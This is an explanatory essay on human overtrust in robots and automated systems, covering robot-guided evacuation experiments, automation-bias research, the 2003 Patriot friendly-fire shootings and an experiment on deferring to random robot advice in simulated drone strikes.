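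Coco suggests that lawmakers consider a crime of negligence for people who use automated weapons, or even strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind, perhaps with lower sentences than for intentional crimes. The hope is that operators will check more carefully if they expect to answer for mistakes. Some early studies found that accountability reduced automation bias, but reviewers disagree about whether it does. Strict liability would also punish operators who had no real chance of catching the error, which is the kind of misplaced blame that Elish calls a crumple zone.

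Prosecuting the commander instead is also difficult. Commanders can be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but on the orthodox view a human subordinate must have committed a crime. If the operator committed no crime because she made an honest mistake, the commander probably can't be guilty of failing to prevent one. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a forbidden act should be enough, even if nobody is culpable for it, which would let a court hold a commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Coco finds no support for this view in case law.

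## Following a faulty robot in a simulated fire

To decide whether an operator was careless to trust a machine, a court needs to know how other people respond to instructions from a machine that has just malfunctioned. The best-known evidence comes from *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), which reports an experiment with a staged fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

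In Georgia Tech's study *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), volunteers, most of them college students, came to a campus building for ten dollars, not knowing that the study involved an emergency. Each of them followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room. The robot had wheels, two arms and a sign that read "Emergency Guide Robot", and a hidden researcher controlled it. It took some volunteers straight to the room, but led others into the wrong room first and drove in a circle twice.

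In the closed conference room, a volunteer filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article. Meanwhile, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When she opened the door, she saw the smoke and the robot, now lit in red, with its arms pointing to an exit at the back of the building. She had come in through a doorway with an exit sign. She had never used the exit the robot was pointing to, and Robinette said in WUSF's *Would You Trust A Robot To Rescue You From A Burning Building?* (2016) that it had no exit sign.

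The main experiment had 26 participants, 13 for each kind of route, and all of them followed the robot. The researchers had expected people who saw the detour to ignore the robot. With only 13 people in that group, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no refusals even if one person in five would normally refuse to follow a robot that had just got lost. And because everyone in both groups followed, the result can't show whether the detour lowered trust a little.

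The researchers then tried worse failures on 16 more people. An experimenter told five of them on the way to the room that the robot had broken down. Another five met a robot that Wagner calls "immobilised" in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*. During the emergency, the robot pointed the last six to a dark room with no visible exit and a sofa partly blocking the doorway.

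| Condition | Volunteers | Followed the robot | Stayed beside it | Went to the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct route to the conference room | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour on the way | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| "Broken" robot (5) or immobilised robot (5) | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot pointing to a dark room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The third row was calculated by subtraction. Robinette told WUSF that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two stood beside it and three went to the front door. For the dark room, Gizmodo (2016) reports that two people squeezed past the sofa, two waited with the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the marked exit. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

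According to the paper's abstract, most people in the dark-room condition did not leave safely the way they had come. Four of the six did not, but only two of those four did what the robot told them. The other two waited, which illustrates a different danger. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner warns that people may delay leaving a burning building because they are waiting for a robot.

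The 26 people in the main experiment may also not have overtrusted the robot at all. It pointed them to a real exit, and as Gizmodo notes, they may have assumed that it was steering them away from the fire. A robot can be bad at finding a conference room and still be able to lead people to an exit. Judging their trust excessive would require knowing how often the robot was right about exits, and a robot controlled by a researcher has no such record. The dark room is a clearer test because people could see that the advice was bad, and most of them didn't take it.

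### On a screen, people stopped following

The result was surprising because people in the same group's online studies often stopped following a robot after one mistake. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) put online workers through almost the same events in a virtual office. A robot led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour, and then an alarm sounded and they had 30 seconds to get out. Of those led directly, 71 per cent followed the robot to an unmarked exit, compared with 24 per cent of those led by a detour. In an earlier pilot by Robinette and Howard, described in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, four of 15 volunteers said they lost trust in a robot when it passed a clearly marked exit and headed for one further away.

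Two online maze experiments in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) suggest that people's motives also affect whether they keep using a faulty robot. Participants chose whether to use a robot guide in one maze and then chose again for a second. In one experiment, a slow exit cost them a bonus of up to a dollar. After using a good guide in the first maze, 25 out of 30 participants chose it again, compared with 42 out of 60 who had used a bad one, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other experiment, participants had to imagine an emergency that they would survive only if they got out within a minute. Of those who had used a good guide, 29 out of 30 chose it again, compared with 31 out of 60 who had used a bad one.

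In both experiments, reported trust fell sharply after the robot failed, but many people in the bonus version still used a robot they said they didn't trust. Some were curious, some expected it to do better next time, and some thought a poor guide was better than none. A few hadn't noticed that it had done badly. In pilot tests, some people spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was.

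Real smoke may not be the reason people followed the robot in the real building but abandoned it in the virtual one, because nobody assigned them at random to the two settings. The people in the real building were mostly students who met a physical robot, while those in the virtual building were online workers who could see a clearly displayed exit sign. Any of these differences could have affected whether they followed the robot. Fear is not an obvious explanation, because Wagner reports that the volunteers in the real building gave the emergency low scores for realism, though they did report a change in how confused they were.

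### Why they followed

The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under time pressure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes their worry that people believed in the robot's "stated purpose" even after seeing it fail. Several participants said that its illuminated sign had made it seem legitimate, but every volunteer saw the same sign, so the experiment can't show what difference it made. Testing that would require some volunteers to meet an unlabelled robot, or a stranger in ordinary clothes pointing the same way. The experiment also had no group without a robot, so nobody knows how many people would have found the back exit anyway.

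People may also follow other people instead of a robot. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation (2023)* describes a simulation in which a robot pointed one way and groups of people ran another. Most participants followed the crowd.

Time pressure alone is a poor explanation for why people followed the faulty robot. People in the virtual office had a countdown on the screen, and most of them still abandoned the robot that had taken a detour. Time pressure might have more effect in a real hallway full of smoke, but the experiment didn't include a slower emergency for comparison.

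Most participants said afterwards that they followed the robot because they thought it knew more than they did, or that nobody would have programmed it to mislead them. This fits what happened at the dark room, where people could check the advice by looking and mostly rejected it. However, the explanations people give for their choices after the event are not always accurate.

Many of the participants may never have compared the two exits. Wagner reports that they were focused on the robot and that few noticed the exit sign. Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues report in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that only a third noticed the doorway they had come in by. Someone who has forgotten about a door hasn't chosen the robot over it. Overlooking the exit would still be dangerous in a fire, but a brighter sign over the door might fix that.

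Washburn and colleagues tested how far inattention and a willingness to cooperate could explain such results. They asked students in a university library to follow a robot that delivered packages. When the robot stopped in front of an emergency exit and beeped, nobody opened the door, even after a minute. That is weak evidence against overtrust, since the students often didn't understand what they were being asked to do. At another stop, half of the participants noticed a nearby emergency exit when the robot only beeped, and none did when it talked. This evidence on attention is more useful, though it comes from only a dozen trials.

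The most serious alternative explanation is that the volunteers trusted the university, not the robot. A student in a campus study can reasonably assume that the researchers will keep her safe. If she suspects that the smoke is part of the study, following the robot is just a way of cooperating. The low realism scores fit this explanation, and so does the fact that the three people who went to the front door asked the experimenter there what was going on. The design can't rule it out because everyone knew they were in a study. But cooperation had limits, since not all six people at the dark room climbed past the sofa.

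The experiment shows that people can follow a robot in an emergency even when it hasn't worked well for them. Half of the 26 participants had just watched it get lost. All of them had met the robot only minutes earlier, so months of reliable service could not have made them complacent.

### A robot at the dormitory door

Researchers can avoid the safe-laboratory problem by testing people who don't know they are in an experiment. For *Piggybacking Robots* (2017), Booth, Tompkin and colleagues put a small wheeled robot outside the locked doors of two Harvard dormitories, where it asked passers-by to let it in. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Signs at the doors told residents not to let strangers in, and less than a week earlier the university had emailed students about thieves who had got in that way.

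Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let the robot in, compared with 10 of 14 groups. When the robot carried a box of cookies and claimed to be delivering for a made-up company called Robot Grub, 16 of 21 people who were alone let it in. A plausible purpose made a large difference, which supports the idea that the sign on the evacuation robot mattered. Most people who were alone refused the plain robot, which also shows that people don't simply do whatever a robot asks.

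In 15 of the trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they had let it in. The researchers asked about concerns only after the encounter, so some people may not have thought of a bomb until then. Harvard SEAS's *Automaton we trust* reports that only one person stopped to consider whether the robot was authorised to enter.

Booth and colleagues count every successful entry by the robot as overtrust, which they define as the belief that a robot will neither deceive people nor put them at risk. That is broader than trusting a machine more than its reliability warrants. Opening a door for a robot carrying a box of cookies may be ordinary politeness. People also do this for strangers, and Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. The students also knew that a stray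 robot on campus was probably somebody's project, so they may have been trusting the university, even though the experiment rules out trust in the experimenters.

### How trust grows with success

In ordinary life, people usually come to rely on a machine after it has worked many times. In *The Development of Overtrust*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021) had 110 people imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their cat at home. They knew that the cat could survive only two and a half days without food. Each day they chose between a jungle trip, which offered pleasant videos and interesting facts, and a dull car journey to check that the cat had eaten. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth.

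Average trust rose from 5.0 out of 10 before the trip to 7.2 after a week and 7.8 after three. The average number of checks fell from 3.2 in the first week to 2.3 in the third. By the end, 64 of the 110 imaginary cats had died, though a check every second day would have saved them all.

Warnings at the start did little to prevent this. Before the trip, people who had watched a video of the robot failing rated their trust at 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who had watched it succeed. After one good week, the scores were 6.8 and 7.6. Neither the video nor bad customer reviews significantly affected the number of checks or how many cats died.

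Some of the growth in trust was reasonable, since three weeks of perfect service is evidence that a robot works. The checks were also deliberately boring and no real cat was at risk, so people may have skipped some checks out of boredom. Still, the experiment shows how someone can already be used to not checking a machine by the time it first fails. This problem also matters for trained operators of automated weapons.

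### Later evacuations, real and virtual

The study closest to a replication of the fire experiment is *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), from Wagner's own group. A smoke alarm went off without warning during a study with 112 people, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95 per cent followed it. This confirms that people readily follow such a robot, but the main comparisons were between individuals and groups and between two robot designs, not between robots that had worked and robots that had failed.

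Realistic emergencies are hard to stage, so the group has also used virtual reality, as Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022). *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, describes a simulation in which a robot guides a participant round a university building and makes two obvious navigation errors. A gunman then attacks, and the robot tells the participant to hide. Finally, it tries to lead them towards the gunman and away from exits that other people have just escaped through.

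This design fixes two weaknesses of the fire experiment. In one condition the robot switches itself off when the shooting starts, which shows what people do without its advice. Before the attack, participants also practise walking around freely and leaving by any exit, so they know they don't have to follow the robot. Holbrook and colleagues say that participants take the crisis seriously, but they don't report how many follow the robot. They are adding a suit that uses electrical stimulation to make virtual injuries hurt, though participants will still know that nobody will really shoot them.

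### Getting people to stop following

Robinette's main proposal was that a robot should admit its mistakes and tell people when not to trust it. The fire experiment included a rough test of this. An experimenter told five volunteers that the robot had broken down, and at least four followed it anyway. But they heard this before the alarm, and the virtual office study suggests that timing matters. Some robots in that study apologised for the detour or promised to do better. These messages had no significant effect right after the detour, but during the emergency they made people about as willing to follow the robot as if it had never gone wrong.

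A warning at that moment might stop people just as effectively, but the study tested only messages meant to win trust back. One of these, "This exit is closer", persuaded people to follow the robot, although the exit was about as far away as the marked one. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, also found that explanations made people more likely to follow a robot when the crowd was going elsewhere. Explanations could therefore make overtrust worse if the robot is wrong.

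Being open about how a robot works may not prevent misplaced trust either. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and participants tended to believe the robot whether it was more or less transparent. Many were likely to follow its recommendation even when they suspected a malfunction. People misremember, so believing the robot wasn't necessarily a mistake.

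In the periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues, a tone of voice that marked every error helped students reject bad advice. But a robot lost in a smoky building may not detect its error, and Robinette acknowledged in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that robots would first have to recognize their mistakes.

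## The Patriot missile shootings of 2003 and automation bias

If a machine can't detect its own mistakes, its users have to catch them by checking other information. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier ran flight-simulator experiments to find out whether people do this. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red or the plane on the map passed a marker, the student had to press the correct button.

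Half of the students also had an automated aid, which announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave false prompts on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
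| Ordinary events handled correctly (out of 88) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed when the aid gave no prompt (out of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False prompts obeyed (out of 6) | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses overall (out of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce (errors of omission), while students without it missed 3 per cent of those events. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its false prompts (errors of commission), although the gauges or the map showed that the prompts were wrong.

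The aid still helped overall. With it, each student handled about eleven more ordinary events correctly, but got about six others wrong because of the aid's mistakes. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the consequences of the mistakes. Pressing the wrong button in a simulator matters little, but a false prompt in an air-defence system can lead a crew to shoot down a friendly plane.

The aid was right 94 per cent of the time, but the students guessed about 82 per cent on average. Those who felt more strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to obey more of its false prompts (a correlation of 0.66). So people can rely on a machine too much even when they underestimate how reliable it is.

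Professional pilots make such errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. Making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, perhaps only because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also "remembered" seeing cues they had expected but that weren't there. An operator who tells an inquiry that she checked the other instruments may therefore be sincerely mistaken.

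### Attention and time

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed research of this kind in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* and explained the errors mainly in terms of attention. A person with several things to do looks less often at whatever a machine seems to be handling, and spends the time on tasks that nobody else will do. This explains errors of omission. It can also lead to errors of commission, because the person never looks at the gauge that contradicts the machine, or looks at it without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

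One of Skitka's results fits this account poorly. Students with the aid and students without it showed no significant difference in how well they followed the target. If those with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the target, they should have followed it better. They may not have put the spare attention to any particular use.

Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, applied this research to military command in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She argued that high levels of automation suit rigid tasks in which the system rarely fails, but advised against them in military command, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable. Armed forces most want automation when people have too little time to decide, especially in missile defence, but people then also have too little time to check the system's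 output.

### The Army's automatic mode

Patriot is the US Army's system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar finds an object, its software classifies it, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise each shot and is, in military terms, "in the loop". In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it, and that person is "on the loop".

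*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the best account of how the Army came to use Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley is an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s. The engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where software can more easily misidentify objects, and the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews used it anyway against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile requires steps too complex and too quick for people to carry out.

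The Army came home proud of Patriot, but then staffed the system with less experienced crews and trained them less. In 1992 Hawley warned against reliance on the automatic mode in an unpublished paper, but it had no effect. He therefore has a stake in showing that he was right, but the Army's own briefing after the 2003 war supports part of his account. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports the briefing's finding that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened.

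### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two British Tornados were returning to an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the shooting that followed.

As the second Tornado began its descent, at about 18,000 feet, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad because they were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen now marked the jet as a missile coming straight at them, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

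Friendly aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) device that replies to a coded signal. The battery sent the signal and got no reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery hadn't loaded it.

The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could consult battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry considered that they would probably have recognised the aircraft as friendly if they had had a wider view of the airspace.

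The crew fired, and the missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The crew obeyed the rules of engagement for self-defence when they fired.

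The British inquiry into the Tornado shooting found that the Patriot crew launched the missile. Their mistake was therefore one of commission, and a rule that a person must approve every shot would not have prevented it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) also reports that in some of the Patriot incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the shot. Popular accounts often describe an error of omission instead, in which the crew does nothing. Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* quotes the scholar Heather Roff, who describes a screen announcing that the system will fire unless somebody acts, and operators who didn't act.

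### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before it fired at anything else. According to Hawley, they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April two US Navy F/A-18s were returning to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala, in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official summary by US Central Command, which ran the war. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also recorded it as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was under attack. Each report made the other units more confident. The centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot,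 Lieutenant Nathan White.

In Hawley's account, by contrast, electromagnetic interference produced a false missile track on the radar. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

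The two versions involve different mistakes. If the centre ordered a launch, it acted on a false classification, as the students did when they obeyed a false prompt. If the officer only wanted to prepare, he either didn't know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. Even an officer who doubted the track might have ordered the launchers readied as a precaution. The standby rule was meant to give people a chance to recheck a track before firing, but it worked only if everyone remembered that readying a launcher would fire it.

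In both versions, several people were involved and none of them caught the error. A second experiment by Skitka makes this less surprising. In it, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs missed about as many events and obeyed about as many false prompts as the students working alone. Among the Patriot crews, a second opinion probably made things worse, because each battery treated the other's report as confirmation. If interference misled both radars, the reports were not independent and should not have made the crews more confident.

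Central Command decided that nobody deserved punishment. Hawley says an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer at the command centre for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### How much automation bias explains

The British inquiry listed eight factors that contributed to the loss of the Tornado. Only one, firing doctrine and training, was directly about trust in the system. The others included the software's criteria, the rules of engagement, the faulty IFF, the battery's isolation and the aircraft's planned route. Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame.

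The laboratory findings apply only partly to the Tornado shooting. Skitka's students had only to look at gauges that were always right, but the Patriot crew had no such gauges. The one check we know they made was for an IFF reply, and its absence supported the software's classification. This was hardly a separate check, because the software had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile. A faulty transmitter in the Tornado therefore misled both the software and the crew.

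The crews also thought they were about to be hit. A crew that believed there was one chance in three that the object was a missile might fire even though they thought the software was probably wrong, because waiting could kill them. So their decision to fire doesn't show how much they trusted the software.

Whether the crews trusted Patriot too much depends on which error rate one uses. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the war and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, succeeding against eight and probably the ninth. It also shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. But those two aircraft made up 18 per cent of the 11 targets it engaged. According to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, that 18 per cent led the general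 in charge of the Army's air-defence centre to ask for a study of human performance.

The second figure is closer to what a crew needs when a missile symbol appears. Real missiles were so rare, and friendly aircraft so common, that even a tiny rate of misclassification could produce a large share of false alarms. A crew can't calculate that share in a minute, and on the third day of the war it didn't have the figures to do so. The Army could have prepared for this problem, because it knew in advance that the sky would be full of friendly aircraft.

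Poor identification equipment was a serious problem in itself. The Defense Science Board said that the encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises. UPI (2003) describes a simulated battle in which friendly jets strayed into zones reserved for missiles. Patriot batteries "fired on" them 50 per cent of the time when IFF and radio were jammed, and 6 per cent of the time when IFF was working again. The crews presumably trusted their software in both conditions, so much of the difference must come from the information they could get from the equipment. In a third incident in 2003, a US pilot also mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

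Automation bias explains the Army's conduct better than it explains the crew's actions during their minute at the screen. The Army trained crews to trust the system and to fire early, which discouraged them from looking for contrary evidence. The inquiry found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, which suggests that this training mattered. To measure the bias in the crew itself, researchers would have to show the same track to many trained crews, some with the missile symbol and some without, and count how often each group fired. The inquiry examined a single event, so it could not make this comparison.

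### The Navy's version

US Navy warships carry a similar system, Aegis. Like Patriot, it can identify and fire on threats by itself while people watch, but Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy have used this ability very differently. 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify each track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may well be malfunctioning.

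The comparison shows that the technology doesn't determine how much people rely on it. A service can choose the default mode, decide how many people look at a track, and tell them how often the equipment fails. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the Navy's way is safer. Kahn and colleagues give no figures for how often either service's crews overrule the system, and ships and land batteries have different crews and face different threats. Under the same Navy manual, sailors must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct IFF reply comes. A Navy crew following that rule might have shot down the Tornado as well.

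The Navy had a worse disaster in July 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. The crew were fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before. They apparently saw the threat they feared, and relying more on the system's data might have saved the airliner.

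This shooting wasn't a case of automation bias, and it shows why a service can't solve the problem just by telling crews to trust machines less. But it doesn't show that the Navy's sceptical training caused the mistake. The manual that Kahn and colleagues quote appeared three years after the shooting, so it is poor evidence of what the crew had learned.

### Training and its limits

Skitka's second experiment also compared ways of training people. She told some students that they could verify the aid's prompts, and others that they had to. A third group also had to verify them, and learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. On average, the three groups obeyed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six false prompts. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt made no difference, and none of the training reduced the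 number of events students missed when the aid was silent.

So ordering people to check is a weak remedy, and explaining how people go wrong works somewhat better. Even the best-trained group obeyed more than 40 per cent of the false prompts, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias. But these were students with minutes of training, and Patriot crews could have months.

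According to *Not by widgets alone* in Armed Forces Journal, the Army's researchers saw the main human failing as a loss of effective control over the Patriot system. They recommended that the Army rethink the system's automation so that operators could control it, and reconsider how much expertise a crew needs. The Defense Science Board also called for more operator control, with changes to software, displays and training.

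By 2017, according to Hawley, the Army had accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, added oversight of decisions to fire, and taught trainees how to question a classification. But it had not made training much longer, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became highly skilled at this one. When tests of new Patriot software departed from the script, crews still made mistakes like those of 2003.

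Hawley also doubts that better training would be enough, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that almost always works. The general who commissioned the study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". An operator who has done nothing for hours has to understand the whole situation before she can judge whether to step in, and by then it may be too late.

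The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, imposed the most drastic remedy. After the second shooting, it forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This gave the final decision to someone with a wider view of the airspace, but a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can get permission. Hawley writes that the order in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that luckily Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. He still supports automatic engagement against a large missile attack, when operators who checked every track would be overwhelmed.

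## Two experiments on identifying targets with AI advice

The inquiries into the Patriot shootings could not establish how often the same crews would have fired if their screens had shown something else. Experimenters can make that comparison if they accept made-up targets and untrained volunteers. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to decide which targets a simulated drone should bomb, and had a robot give them random advice.

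In each of 12 trials, the participant watched eight greyscale aerial photographs of buildings, each for 650 milliseconds with no pause in between. Four were marked with a tick for enemy fighters and four with a tilde for civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol and stayed on the screen for as long as she wanted. She had to say from memory whether enemies or civilians were there and rate her confidence from 0 to 100.

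The robot then agreed or disagreed with her. It turned towards the photographs as if looking at them, but it had no software for processing images, and its program made it disagree in half of the trials, regardless of whether she was right. She identified the target and rated her confidence a second time. The robot commented once more, for instance by thanking her for changing her mind, and she decided whether to fire a missile or withdraw. If she fired, she saw the site explode. Nobody told her whether she had identified the target correctly.

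The first experiment took place in a laboratory at the University of California, Merced, mostly with students in their early twenties. The second took place online with an older and more varied group of Americans.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First identifications that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
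| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Identifications that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first identification, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants in the first experiment gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. As a result, they were right more often than the roughly 46 per cent expected if they had reversed 58.3 per cent of their answers at random. Holbrook and colleagues report the same tendency in the second experiment, but their percentages are hard to reconcile with it. Reversing 67.3 per cent of answers at random would have left people right about 45 per cent of the time, and the reported figure is lower. The percentages are consistent with the tendency only if people's first answers were much more accurate than usual in the trials where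 the robot disagreed.

In the second experiment, but not the first, people changed their answers in about two-thirds of their disagreements with the robot. UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), wrongly reports this as about two-thirds of people. The number of people who changed their minds can't be worked out from this figure, because each participant had six disagreements with the robot. Everyone might have given way four times, or two-thirds of them might have given way every time and the rest never. The press release's figure of about 50 per cent for the accuracy of people's final choices applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all trials of the first experiment, final accuracy was about 63 per cent, because people almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed.

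### What made the robot persuasive

Half of the students in the first experiment met a life-sized humanoid robot in the room, and the other half saw it projected on a screen. Those who met it in person rated it slightly more intelligent (4.09 versus 3.86 out of 5), but its physical presence had no detectable effect on how often students deferred to its advice.

The second experiment compared three robots shown on a screen. People reversed 67.9 per cent of their identifications when an expressive humanoid disagreed with them, 68.9 per cent when a machine with cameras and no face disagreed in the same voice and words, and 65.1 per cent when that machine showed its verdict only as text. Holbrook and colleagues see a modest effect of human-likeness, which they attribute more to the robot's conversation than to its body.

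But people rated the three designs as similarly human-like, at 2.61, 2.54 and 2.30 on a five-point scale, and even the third robot had explained the task to them aloud. The experiment is therefore a weak test of human-likeness, though the small effect fits the earlier evidence that human-likeness changes what people say about trust more than what they do.

People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred to it more often. In the second experiment, participants also rated ability at the task, giving the robot 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their answers at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not just to be polite or obedient. That is plausible, but participants gave these ratings after the last trial, when anyone who had repeatedly followed the robot had a reason to think well of it. Other research found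 that people who thought an AI was more intelligent took more of its advice, but Freire and colleagues similarly caution that this research did not show that one caused the other.

### Whether it was reasonable to give way

The robot was right half of the time, and people trusted it more than that accuracy warranted, which is what overtrust means. Whether they were also unreasonable depends on what they could have known about the robot.

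Suppose a participant is right with probability p, and her adviser, whose mistakes are independent of hers, is right with probability q. There are only two possible answers, so when the two disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that the adviser is right and she is wrong is q(1 − p). The probability that she is right and the adviser is wrong is p(1 − q). Given that they disagree, the probability that the adviser is right is therefore:

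q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

This is more than a half whenever q is greater than p, so she should follow whichever of them is more accurate. The table applies the formula to someone who is right 72 per cent of the time, like the average student in the first experiment.

| Adviser's accuracy (q) | Probability that the adviser is right in a disagreement | Expected disagreements in 12 trials |
|---|---|---|
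| 0.50 | 0.28 | 6.0 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 4.8 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 4.4 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 | 3.6 |

A student who deferred to the robot's random advice therefore made a mistake about 72 times in 100. If the robot had been right 80 per cent of the time, deferring would have been the better choice.

The students did not know q and could not measure it. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but also that it was programmed to process images like these, and it agreed with them in the practice trial. They could reasonably have guessed that it was very accurate, because they had to read a tick or a tilde and remember it for a few seconds, which is hard for a person at that speed and easy for a computer. If the robot had been that accurate, the unreasonable participants would have been those who kept their own answers.

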